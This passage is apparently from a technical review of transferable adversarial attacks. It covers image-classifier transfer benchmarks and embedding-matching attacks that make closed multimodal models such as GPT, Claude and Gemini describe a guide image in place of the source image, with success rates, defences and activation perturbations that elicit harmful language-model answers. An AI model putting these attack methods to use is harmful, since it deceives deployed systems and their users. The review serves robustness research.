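| BFA | 24.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Perturbation decay | 14.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

BFA and perturbation decay, two of the strongest untargeted attacks, almost never produce the chosen label on a victim. They usually fail on the surrogate too, so the problem begins before transfer. BFA plausibly fails because its feature weights describe what supports or opposes the correct label, and removing that support does not lead to any particular wrong label. Perturbation decay's failure is harder to explain, because CFM still worked fairly well when it mixed in only the image's own features. Perturbation decay applies its interference at every step and at a fixed strength, which may prevent the search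 from reaching the target, but the benchmark does not test this.

Including the surrogate in an average can hide large differences. In an average over thirteen models, a surrogate that the attack always fools adds 7.7 points, even if the attack fools no victims. The published averages for the raw-score attack and feature-space fine-tuning differ by only 1.5 points, but without the surrogate, the raw-score attack succeeds nearly twice as often. The effect is even larger in a test by Byun and colleagues, where an attack built on Inception-v3 with random resizing averaged 12.8% over ten networks. It succeeded 99.2% of the time on the surrogate and 3.1% on the other nine.

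Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate representations consistently beats manipulating output scores. Their results do not support "consistently", because feature-space fine-tuning transfers less well than the raw-score attack. CFM also maximises an output score, and uses hidden features only to make that score harder to maximise.

Among the defences, CFM succeeds 54.2% of the time against the feature-guided denoiser and less than 1% of the time against each of the other four. Targeted attacks can do better at this budget. OPS, which combines transformations of the input with random perturbations, succeeds 45.2% of the time on the adversarially trained network, but only 19.7% of the time on VGG-16. Its published average is 37.7%, the same as CFM's, so the averages don't show which attack works better on a given model.

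### Weights, image size and file format

Two studies that both use ResNet-50 may use different weights. The developers of torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks, have replaced its ResNet weights with ones trained using stronger data augmentation. Wang and colleagues report that the new versions are more robust, and recommend using the library's default weights. A paper should record the exact version of the weights because the default can change again.

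Reported success rates for CFM differ widely even between similar setups. Byun and colleagues also used an ImageNet-compatible set of 1,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 surrogate, the same budget and 300 steps. They report 84.7% success on VGG-16 and 4.3% on ViT, while the benchmark reports 54.2% and 21.6%. They kept the photographs at 299 by 299 pixels and added random resizing. Either choice could contribute to the difference, and the model weights may also have differed.

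*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that adversarial images transfer significantly less well after being resized to fit the victim model. To avoid this, the study used cropping for networks with smaller inputs and a white border for those with larger ones. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real service might resize the images it receives.

Some researchers test images before rounding their colour values to the whole numbers that ordinary image files store. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that this rounding can make the model's answer correct again. The risk is greatest for attacks that look for the smallest possible change. With a budget of 16, rounding a change of 12.8 to 13 should matter little, but a change of 0.4 could disappear. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing them, though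 JPG compression alters the perturbation further.

### Unequal computation and categories

Attacks with the same number of steps do not always cost the same, because some compute several gradients per step. Byun and colleagues measured the time to make one targeted image on the same graphics card, and the average success of each attack on one slightly robust network and five transformers:

| Attack added to random resizing | Seconds per image | Average success (%) |
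|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 10.5 |
| CFM | 3.72 | 30.8 |
| Mixing in other images' pixels | 9.73 | 15.9 |
| Averaging over five image brightnesses | 16.16 | 22.0 |
| Averaging over five nearby points | 19.83 | 21.6 |

CFM gives the best result here for little extra time. The slowest attack takes six times as long as the baseline because it computes six gradients per step instead of one. A comparison with equal compute would give the baseline more steps, or plot each attack's success against the number of gradients computed.

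Wang and colleagues also advise against ranking attacks from different categories, because an attacker can often combine them, for instance by using transformed images with an objective based on hidden features. The other categories are still relevant, however. In the untargeted test, the best attack that works only by improving the gradient averages 77.5% and OPS averages 91.2%, both well above BFA. A new feature-guided attack that beats only FIA and NAA may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker.

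The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. The benchmark classes CFM as an attack with a new objective, but classes another method that mixes in clean features as one that modifies the surrogate. Nakka and Salzmann's attack, which trains a generator to push hidden features apart, is in a third category. It averages 75.1%, more than any attack in the untargeted table above.

### One surrogate is too few

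Transfer between two networks may be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, adversarial images built on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those built on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. The best family of surrogates also varied with the attack.

Earlier results published with *TransferAttack* used ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Averaged over the eleven victims, FIA succeeded 28.2% of the time and the momentum attack 35.8%. FIA was therefore 7.6 points worse than momentum, whereas in the later results it was 3.1 points better. NAA did better than both, at 45.0%. The photographs and some victims also changed between the two sets of results, so the change of surrogate may not explain the whole reversal, but neither set supports a general ranking of FIA and momentum.

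### What a report of transfer should state

A sound report of a transfer experiment would give enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and enough separate scores to show where the attack works:

- The exact weights of the surrogate and every victim, the size of their inputs, and how the researchers resized or cropped the images.
- How they chose the photographs and target labels, and how many unaltered photographs each victim misclassifies. For targeted attacks, the report should also say how often a victim already gives the target label.
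- The perturbation budget, step size, number of steps, loss and any added techniques such as momentum or random resizing.
- The layer under attack and other tuned settings, and whether the researchers used the test victims to choose them. An attacker without access to a victim could not do this.
- The number of gradients computed per image, the running time and the hardware.
- The file format in which they saved the images before testing, together with a measure of visible change. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, list several such measures, and note that stronger perturbations usually succeed more often but are easier to see.
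- Success on each victim for several different surrogates, with the surrogate's own score in a separate column. Convolutional networks, transformers and defended models need separate averages.
- The uncertainty in each comparison, calculated from paired results on the same photographs.
- The kind of transfer tested. Guo and colleagues distinguish transfer between architectures from transfer between datasets and between tasks, such as from classification to object detection. Success at the first does not establish the other two.

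## Matching image embeddings to mislead multimodal models

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes an image and text as input and responds in text. Attacks on these models reuse the feature-copying idea of Sabour and colleagues. The attacker alters a source image until one or more open image encoders produce nearly the same features for it as for a guide image, then submits the altered image to an MLLM they cannot inspect. The attack succeeds if that model describes the guide image instead of the source.

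### How an image reaches the language model

Most of these attacks use CLIP encoders as surrogates. A CLIP vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector, and adds one extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, each vector takes in information from all the others. After the last layer, the extra vector summarizes the whole image, while the patch vectors keep more detail about particular places. CLIP's training pulls the summary vector toward the embedding of the image's caption and away from the embeddings of other captions.

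*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses three such encoders, which most of the other studies also use. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ViT-B/32 produces 49 patch vectors, ViT-B/16 produces 196 and ViT-g-14 produces 256.

An MLLM passes its encoder's vectors through a connecting network to the language model, which receives nothing else about the image. If two MLLMs share an encoder, an attack on that encoder can mislead both. According to *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo all use OpenAI's CLIP, while BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use another version called EVA CLIP. Transfer from CLIP to LLaVA is therefore fairly easy, as it was when Ganeshan and colleagues fooled a captioning system using a close relative of its network. The makers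 of commercial models mostly keep their encoders secret, so an attack on those models has to rely on features that separately trained encoders may share.

### Matching the summary vector

AttackVLM, introduced in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), started from a caption that the attacker wanted the victim to produce. One version moved the image's summary vector toward the caption's text embedding. The other first used a text-to-image generator to draw the caption, then matched the altered image to that drawing. With $z(x)$ for the summary vector, $x_s$ for the source and $x_g$ for the guide, the second version solves

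$$\max_{\|x'-x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \cos\left(z(x'),\, z(x_g)\right)$$

Matching the adversarial image's embedding to the caption's embedding gave a higher similarity to the caption on the surrogate, but matching it to another image's embedding transferred better. Later attacks kept the image-to-image objective and usually used an ordinary photograph as the guide image.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the perturbations in failed attacks on commercial models looked almost like uniform noise. At each step, their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop covering between half and all of the altered image and enlarges it to full size. It then raises the cosine similarity between the crop's summary vector and the guide's, averaged over the three CLIP encoders. Because many different crops must resemble the guide, the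 perturbation cannot depend on one exact framing.

The version without crops reached the highest similarity to the guide on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the victims. Close matching on a surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of transfer, at least when the attacker matches only one view of the image. Very small crops also worked less well. On GPT-4o, crops covering 10% to 40% of the image had a 57% success rate, compared with 95% for the standard range.

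The best surrogate depended on the victim. Leaving out ViT-g-14 lowered success from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. Leaving out ViT-B/32 hardly affected either, but lowered success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. Li and colleagues relate this to patch size, since encoders with small patches produce finer perturbations. The three encoders also differ in size and training data, so patch size may not be the cause.

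### Matching patches by optimal transport

Two images can have similar summary vectors while their patches differ considerably. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) built on M-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*. Their method, FOA-Attack, matches the patches as well. It first groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters and represents each cluster by its average. The attacker must then decide which cluster in the altered image should move toward which cluster in the guide.

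Suppose the guide shows a boat on a lake, with one cluster each for boat, water and sky. The cost of matching two clusters is one minus their cosine similarity:

| Cost | Boat | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cluster 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If each cluster moved toward its nearest counterpart, clusters 1 and 2 would both become more like the boat and nothing would become more like the water. Optimal transport prevents this by giving every cluster an equal weight, here one third, and requiring all the weight on one side to go to the other. The plan with the lowest transport cost pairs cluster 1 with water, cluster 2 with the boat and cluster 3 with sky, for a total of $(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3$, or about 0.43. Pairing cluster 1 with the boat, the single match with the lowest cost, would leave only high-cost matches for the others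 and raise the total to about 0.57.

In general, with $c_{ab}$ for the cost of matching cluster $a$ to cluster $b$ and $\pi_{ab}$ for the weight sent between them, the plan solves

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\,c_{ab}, \qquad \sum_b \pi_{ab} = \sum_a \pi_{ab} = \frac{1}{n}$$

FOA-Attack uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation that spreads each cluster's weight over several partners. The attack adds 0.2 times the transport cost to the summary-vector loss and changes the image to lower the sum.

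Part of FOA-Attack's advantage over M-Attack comes from running again with five clusters when the attack fails with three. On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4o, FOA-Attack with three clusters 76%, and FOA-Attack with the second attempt 81%. The second attempt nearly doubled the running time, from 113 to 217 minutes. If failure means failure on the victim model, deciding whether to retry also requires querying that model, which a pure transfer attack does not allow.

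### Frequencies and looser matching

In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues argued that cluster averages mostly repeat what the summary vector already contains. Their FRA-Attack replaces them with frequency components of the list of patch vectors $e_0, \dots, e_{P-1}$:

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{P-1} e_n \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{P}\left(n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

At $k = 0$ every cosine is 1, so $F_0$ is the sum of all the patches. For higher $k$, anything identical in every patch cancels out. The attack keeps the ten strongest components with $k \ge 10$ and matches them to the guide's by optimal transport.

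These "high" frequencies contain broad layout as well as the fine detail about the main object that Yuan and colleagues see in them, because the list runs through the patches row by row. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a smooth change from left to right repeats every 14 entries and contributes at about $k = 28$. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 5 and 20 changed average success by less than one point.

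FRA-Attack's second part filters the gradient before each step, weakening its high spatial frequencies because these may be specific to the surrogate. On Claude Opus 4.6, success was 76.8% with both parts, 72.7% without the filter and 74.0% without the frequency matching. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing the filter raised success slightly, from 50.8% to 53.1%. Using several surrogates had a much larger effect. With ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, FRA-Attack succeeded 23% of the time on Claude and 14% on Gemini, while M-Attack succeeded at most 2% of the time.

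*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) returns to clusters but relaxes the transport rule. In the boat example, cluster 3 has no close match in the guide, yet ordinary transport still gives it a third of the weight. The paper's method, IAU-FOA, replaces the strict rule with a penalty for departing from equal weights, and makes the penalty smaller for clusters without a good match. The best similarities in the table are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, with an average of 0.6. Dividing each by the average and multiplying by the base penalty of 0.2 gives penalties of about 0.27, 0.23 and 0.10, so reducing cluster 3's weight is penalized least.

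IAU-FOA also varies the image's brightness and colour balance during the search, and adds two surrogates to the three CLIP encoders: the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, the full attack averaged 85.5%. Replacing the relaxed rule with ordinary transport lowered the average by only about four points, to 81.2%, while removing patch matching entirely lowered it to 69.2% and removing the brightness and colour changes lowered it to 67.5%.

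The benefit of weighting surrogates unequally is harder to explain. FOA-Attack gives more weight to encoders on which the attack is progressing slowly, while IAU-FOA favours those on which similarity has just risen. Both papers report a gain over equal weights, although their rules are opposite. In the 2026 tests, even random weights did slightly better than equal ones, at 81.7% against 80.0%.

The 2026 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, one step guided by ordinary transport brings a victim closer to the guide than a step that matches all clusters equally. One condition is that moving corresponding clusters together on the surrogate also helps on the victim, while moving mismatched clusters together helps less or does harm. This condition is close to assuming that the two models share features, and the paper does not claim that it holds for any commercial model.

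### Success rates on named models

Both FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA run for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. In the main tests, the researchers pair 1,000 photographs from an adversarial-attack competition with 1,000 guide photographs from MSCOCO. They ask each victim model to describe the altered image and the guide, and count the attack as successful if a language model gives the two descriptions a similarity score of about 0.5 or more.

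The 2025 study used the three CLIP encoders as surrogates:

| Success rate (%), 2025 study | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | 77.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.0 | 38.1 |
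| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3 | 35.3 |

The 2026 study used all five surrogates for every attack in this table:

| Success rate (%), 2026 study | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2 | 34.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 77.6 |

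On six open models, IAU-FOA succeeded between 82.1% and 91.0% of the time. The rate was highest on InternVL3-14B, a larger model from the same family as one of the surrogates.

In August 2026 the researchers added five newer models, the most recent attacked in any of the studies here. IAU-FOA succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6-Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6-Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

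In the earlier study, FOA-Attack rarely fooled the Claude models of 2025 and usually fooled the GPT models, but in the 2026 study it was more successful against Claude than against GPT. Robustness to an attack therefore does not carry over from one model version to the next, and newer versions are not always safer. A change of image encoder could explain the reversal, but the companies have not published enough information to check this.

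Reasoning before answering offers little protection. Yuan and colleagues found that FRA-Attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 46.1% on its reasoning version, with similarly small differences for Claude and Gemini. They suggest that reasoning cannot recover what the encoder has misrepresented.

Yuan and colleagues also ran M-Attack and FOA-Attack against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their four rates are within 2.3 points of those in the table. They used only the three CLIP encoders, so the two extra surrogates seem to have added little to these older attacks.

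The results for AttackVLM conflict. Li and colleagues report 2% success on GPT-4o, while Jia and colleagues report 69.9% in their 2025 study, both with ViT-g-14 as the surrogate and a similarity threshold of 0.3. The gap is too large to be chance and probably comes from a difference in implementation. If the higher figure is right, matching the summary vector was already a strong attack on GPT-4o.

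Comparisons can also confuse the effect of a new objective with the effect of better surrogates, unless every method uses the same set of encoders. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) lists default sets of three encoders for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, four for M-Attack's successor, and five for two newer methods.

### Judging a caption

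Unlike a classifier's label, a description can be partly right, so Li and colleagues labelled each guide image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". They then used GPT-4o to look for these words or near synonyms in the victim model's description, and checked 20% of its output. When M-Attack was used against GPT-4o, the descriptions contained at least one keyword for 82% of images, more than half the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

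Yuan and colleagues avoid hand labelling by having GPT-4o extract up to three nouns from the description of the guide. They call the measure judgment-free, but it still depends on which nouns GPT-4o extracts.

The more common measure asks GPT-4o to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Its instructions reserve 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions with the same general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 for those with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. The threshold for success has a large effect, as Li and colleagues' results for M-Attack on 1,000 images show:

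| Success rate (%) by threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The "over 90%" claim in the paper's title is based on 100 images and the 0.3 threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the same attack makes GPT-4o describe the guide's subject about three times in five, and almost never produces a nearly identical description.

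The threshold can change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5, an attack called AnyAttack scores higher than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% vs. 19.4%) but lower at 0.5 (4.6% vs. 5.5%).

The rates at 0.4 are identical to those at 0.5, and those at 0.6 to those at 0.7, which suggests that the judge gives only a few round scores. The 2025 study counts scores above 0.5 as successes, while the 2026 study by Jia and colleagues also counts scores of exactly 0.5. If many scores are exactly 0.5, the two rules could give quite different rates.

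Other studies score attacks by comparing CLIP embeddings instead of asking a judge. *Chain of Attack* (2024) measures the similarity between the victim model's answer and the target text, along with a success rate judged by a language model. It reports that making large models give an unrelated answer is much easier than making them give a chosen one. *Break the Visual Perception* measures how much the similarity between the image and the model's description falls, which suits an untargeted attack. Even unrelated texts have some similarity, so neither score has an obvious zero point. *MAA* (2025) therefore reports the score for randomly shuffled images as a baseline.

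### Controls

The judged success rate also needs a baseline, as Yuan and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-27B show. Four older attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on eleven other models but 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma. At a threshold of 0.3, their rates were at most 11% on the other models and 54% to 68% on Gemma. Something about Gemma's descriptions probably makes unrelated pairs score highly, since these attacks are unlikely to work only on Gemma. FRA-Attack's 28.0% on Gemma may therefore include many images that would have counted as successes without an attack.

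The most direct control is to run the same procedure on the unaltered source images and subtract their success rate. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack's changes would show whether any disturbance makes the victim model's descriptions vaguer and easier to match. Scoring each altered image against a different, randomly chosen guide would show how often two descriptions agree by chance.

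The judge's instructions also allow a high score when one description contains extra information, so an image could count as a success if its description mentions both the original dog and the boat from the guide image. Also comparing that description with the source image's description would separate attacks that replace the original content from those that only add to it.

Models can describe the same image differently each time, so each image needs several descriptions. GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the models under attack, so a second judge, or people rating a sample, would show how far the results depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

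The results also depend on which images are used. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the 100 pairs used for its ablations but 75.0% on all 1,000. Two other attacks also did about ten points better on the smaller set, so those pairs seem to be easier. The researchers tuned the number of clusters and the transport penalty on the commercial models they were attacking, which may inflate the reported rates.

### Defences

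The simplest defences process the image before the model receives it. Averaged over six commercial models and 100 image pairs, IAU-FOA's success rate changed as follows:

| Defence | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits per channel) | 77.8 |
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 73.7 |
| ComDefend (learned compression) | 61.8 |
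| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5 |
| DISCO (learned purification) | 58.7 |

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, does about as well as the two learned methods. Each defence stops fewer than half of the attacks.

The evidence on blurring is inconsistent. In the 2025 study, Gaussian blur lowered FOA-Attack's success on GPT-4o only from 81% to 72%. Yuan and colleagues found that a mild Gaussian blur lowered FRA-Attack's success from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash, and from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies tested different attacks on different models, and may have used different blurs. The large drops in Yuan and colleagues' results also count against their argument that filtering the gradient makes the perturbation survive such smoothing.

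Cropping images to the central 90% of their width and height did not protect GPT-5.4 from FRA-Attack, which succeeded 59% of the time, more than without the crop. The attack trains on random crops, so it would be expected to withstand cropping.

The attacks in these tests are designed without accounting for the filter, so an attacker who includes it in the search might do better. A filter also has to leave ordinary images recognisable, which testers can check by comparing descriptions of clean images before and after filtering.

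Another option is to make the encoder more robust. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training both to CLIP and to the later stage in which LLaVA learns to follow instructions about images. The resulting models resisted targeted attacks with budgets of 4 and 8 out of 255 and still produced good captions, often with twice the caption score of earlier robust versions. Attacks succeeded more often at 16 out of 255, the budget used in most of the transfer studies. An older method called TeCoA resisted better at that budget, but its captions were the worst of the robust models at a budget of 4. The researchers suspect that TeCoA gains robustness by discarding useful visual information.

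## Perturbing hidden activations directly

All the attacks described so far alter the image, even when the attacker chooses the changes by their effect on hidden features. Gupta and colleagues studied attacks that leave the image unchanged and add a vector to a hidden layer. In October 2025 they proposed that these activation perturbations, unlike altered inputs, transfer between networks only if the networks' hidden vectors are geometrically aligned. They wanted to explain why altered images transfer readily between image classifiers, while two earlier studies had failed to make certain image attacks transfer between multimodal models.

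### Two networks with the same function

Their mathematical argument uses a network that computes a single score as a weighted sum of $H$ hidden features:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any invertible $H \times H$ matrix $Q$ gives a second network with different features and different weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

The score of the second network is

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

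The two networks therefore give every image the same score, although their hidden vectors may look unrelated. This includes any altered image $x + \delta$, so input attacks transfer fully however the attacker chose $\delta$. Feature copying also transfers, even though the networks don't agree neuron by neuron. If an altered image has exactly the guide image's features in the first network, multiplying both feature vectors by $Q^{-1}$ shows that they also match in the second.

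Activation perturbations behave differently. Adding a vector $v$ to the hidden layer changes the first network's score by $w \cdot v$, and the second network's by

$$\tilde w \cdot v = (Q^\top w)\cdot v = w \cdot (Qv)$$

The second network responds to $v$ as the first would respond to $Qv$, which may point in a completely different direction.

For example, let $w = (1, 2)$, let an image have features $(2, 1)$, and let the network's answer change when the score falls below zero. The score is 4. If $Q$ is a counterclockwise turn of 90 degrees, the second network represents the image as $(1, -2)$ and has weights $(2, -1)$, so its score is also 4.

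| Vector added to the hidden layer | Score in the first network | Score in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 4 |
| (−3, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The vector $(-1, -2)$ points opposite to the first network's weights, which makes it the most efficient attack on that network, but it has no effect on the second. The vector $(-3, -1)$ is about 41% longer and changes both networks' answers.

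If $w^\top Q = w^\top$, every activation perturbation has the same effect in both networks. The second vector shows that a single perturbation $v$ can transfer even when this condition fails. It needs only $w \cdot (Qv) = w \cdot v$, which many vectors satisfy. An attacker must know both networks to tell which vectors these are.

The second network is no more robust than the first. Adding $Q^{-1}v$ to its hidden layer does exactly the same damage as adding $v$ to the first network's, because $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel again. Someone who could record both networks' activations on the same images could estimate $Q$ by regression and convert $v$ into $Q^{-1}v$. Anyone who can add a vector to the victim's hidden layer can probably also read that layer. The theory therefore concerns vectors that the attacker reuses unchanged, as Gupta and colleagues did in their experiments.

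### How much transfers under a random rotation

Suppose the attacker knows only the first network and may add any vector of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$. The largest increase in the score comes from a vector along the weights, $v^* = \epsilon\, w / \|w\|$, and the opposite vector lowers the score by as much. The share of this effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qv^*)}{w \cdot v^*} = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = u \cdot (Qu), \qquad u = \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

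A value of 1 means full transfer, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means the perturbation moves the second network's score in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues take $Q$ to be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, with all orientations equally likely. Then $Qu$ is a vector of length 1 that may point in any direction with equal probability, and $R$ is its component along $u$. Since $Qu$ and $-Qu$ are equally likely, the average of $R$ is 0. The squares of the $H$ components of a unit vector add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square averages $1/H$. The standard deviation of $R$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{H}$. For large $H$, $R$ is approximately normally distributed, and the average size of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation:

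$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 512$, the width of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, this is about 0.035. A perturbation that lowers the first network's score by 10 will typically change the second network's score by about 0.35, and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

Gupta and colleagues describe the magnitude of the damage as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by their own formula it falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$, so a layer must be four times as wide to halve it. What falls exponentially is the probability that $R$ exceeds a fixed size $t$:

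$$\Pr\left(|R| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

| Features in the layer | Average size of $R$ | Upper limit on the chance that at least 10% transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 1 in 6 |
| 2,048 | 1.8% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | 1 in 390 million |

The model also suggests that a vector built against several networks at once can succeed on all of them and still fail on every other network. Suppose $n$ networks have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. The best single vector against all of them points along the sum of their weight vectors and has $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the full effect on each network. With eight networks, that is about 35%, which may be enough if the perturbation budget is large. But the weights of a ninth network point in another random direction, so this vector affects it no more than a vector built against just one of the eight would.

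Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but in some ways they differ by less. Many networks set each neuron's negative activations to zero, so rotating a hidden layer would usually change what the network computes, while reordering its neurons would not, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Under a random reordering, the average of $R$ is the square of the mean weight divided by the mean squared weight. If half the weights are 1 and half are 3, the average is $2^2/5$, so 80% of the effect survives on average. If the weights are balanced around zero, the average is 0, as with a rotation. The random rotation is therefore best treated as an illustration of how transfer can fail, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

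### Ten copies of ResNet-18

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds and all reached about 95% accuracy. They then searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They optimised each perturbation against one, three, five or seven networks and tried $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the chosen label.

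The pixel attacks succeeded about as often on new networks as on the networks used to build them, or slightly less often. The activation perturbations worked on the networks used to build them but transferred little or not at all. A larger budget made them more successful on those networks but not on new ones, and using more networks to build them did not improve transfer either. Both results are consistent with the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 version of the work, reports that activation perturbations also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

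The exception was layer 1, where some perturbations partly transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at this depth. Another possible reason is that training from a different seed may scramble the order of a convolutional layer's channels, but the positions within each channel still correspond to places in the picture. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, early channels have 32 by 32 positions and the last ones only 4 by 4. An early perturbation could therefore carry a spatial pattern, such as a rough outline of the target class, that other networks can still use. Shuffling the perturbation's channels before adding it to another network would test this. If the spatial pattern matters most, the partial transfer should survive.

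### Whether the budgets are comparable

The pixel and activation attacks were not necessarily equally strong, even though their budgets were numerically equal. One reason is that the scale of activations varies between networks. Suppose two networks are identical except that the second's features are ten times as large and the weights applied to those features are a tenth as large. The networks compute the same function, and their feature vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but adding the same vector to both sets of features has only a tenth of the effect on the second network.

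The maximum size of a perturbation also depends on how many values it can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while an early layer of the usual ResNet-18 outputs 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions, or 65,536 activations. If each value can change by up to $\epsilon$, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to about $55\epsilon$ in the image and $256\epsilon$ in the layer.

The pixel budgets are hard to interpret without knowing how the pixel values were scaled. If they run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 is about 64 out of 255, four times the usual limit, and a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the picture with one of the target class. Such an image would transfer, because any accurate classifier should give it the new label. If the researchers first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, as is common, 0.25 corresponds to about 16 out of 255 and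 the attacks are more conventional.

These differences make it unwise to compare the success rates of the two kinds of attack directly, but they do not easily explain why activation perturbations failed to transfer. The perturbations were strong enough to control the networks they came from, and making them stronger did not improve transfer to the others.

A comparison could avoid the problem of budgets by starting from a pixel attack that transfers. The attacker would record the change $u$ that the altered image causes in the surrogate's features at some layer. In the surrogate, adding $u$ to the clean image's features affects all later layers exactly as the altered image does. The attacker would then try both the image and the vector on the victim. If only the image fools the victim, the vector must have failed because the victim's layer has different coordinates or a different scale.

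### Language models and two measures of similarity

Gupta and colleagues found that activation perturbations designed to elicit harmful answers from language models transferred consistently between fine-tuned versions of one model, but rarely between independently developed models. To see whether alignment could explain the difference, they compared the models' activations on 100 samples of web text, using both average cosine similarity and CKA:

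| Similarity | Pairs among 13 versions of one model | Pairs of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Above 0.9 | Below 0.05 |
| CKA | Above 0.99 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Cosine similarity cleanly separates the fine-tuned versions from the independent pairs, but CKA does not. Some independent pairs have an average cosine similarity close to zero but a CKA near 0.99, almost as high as that of the fine-tuned versions.

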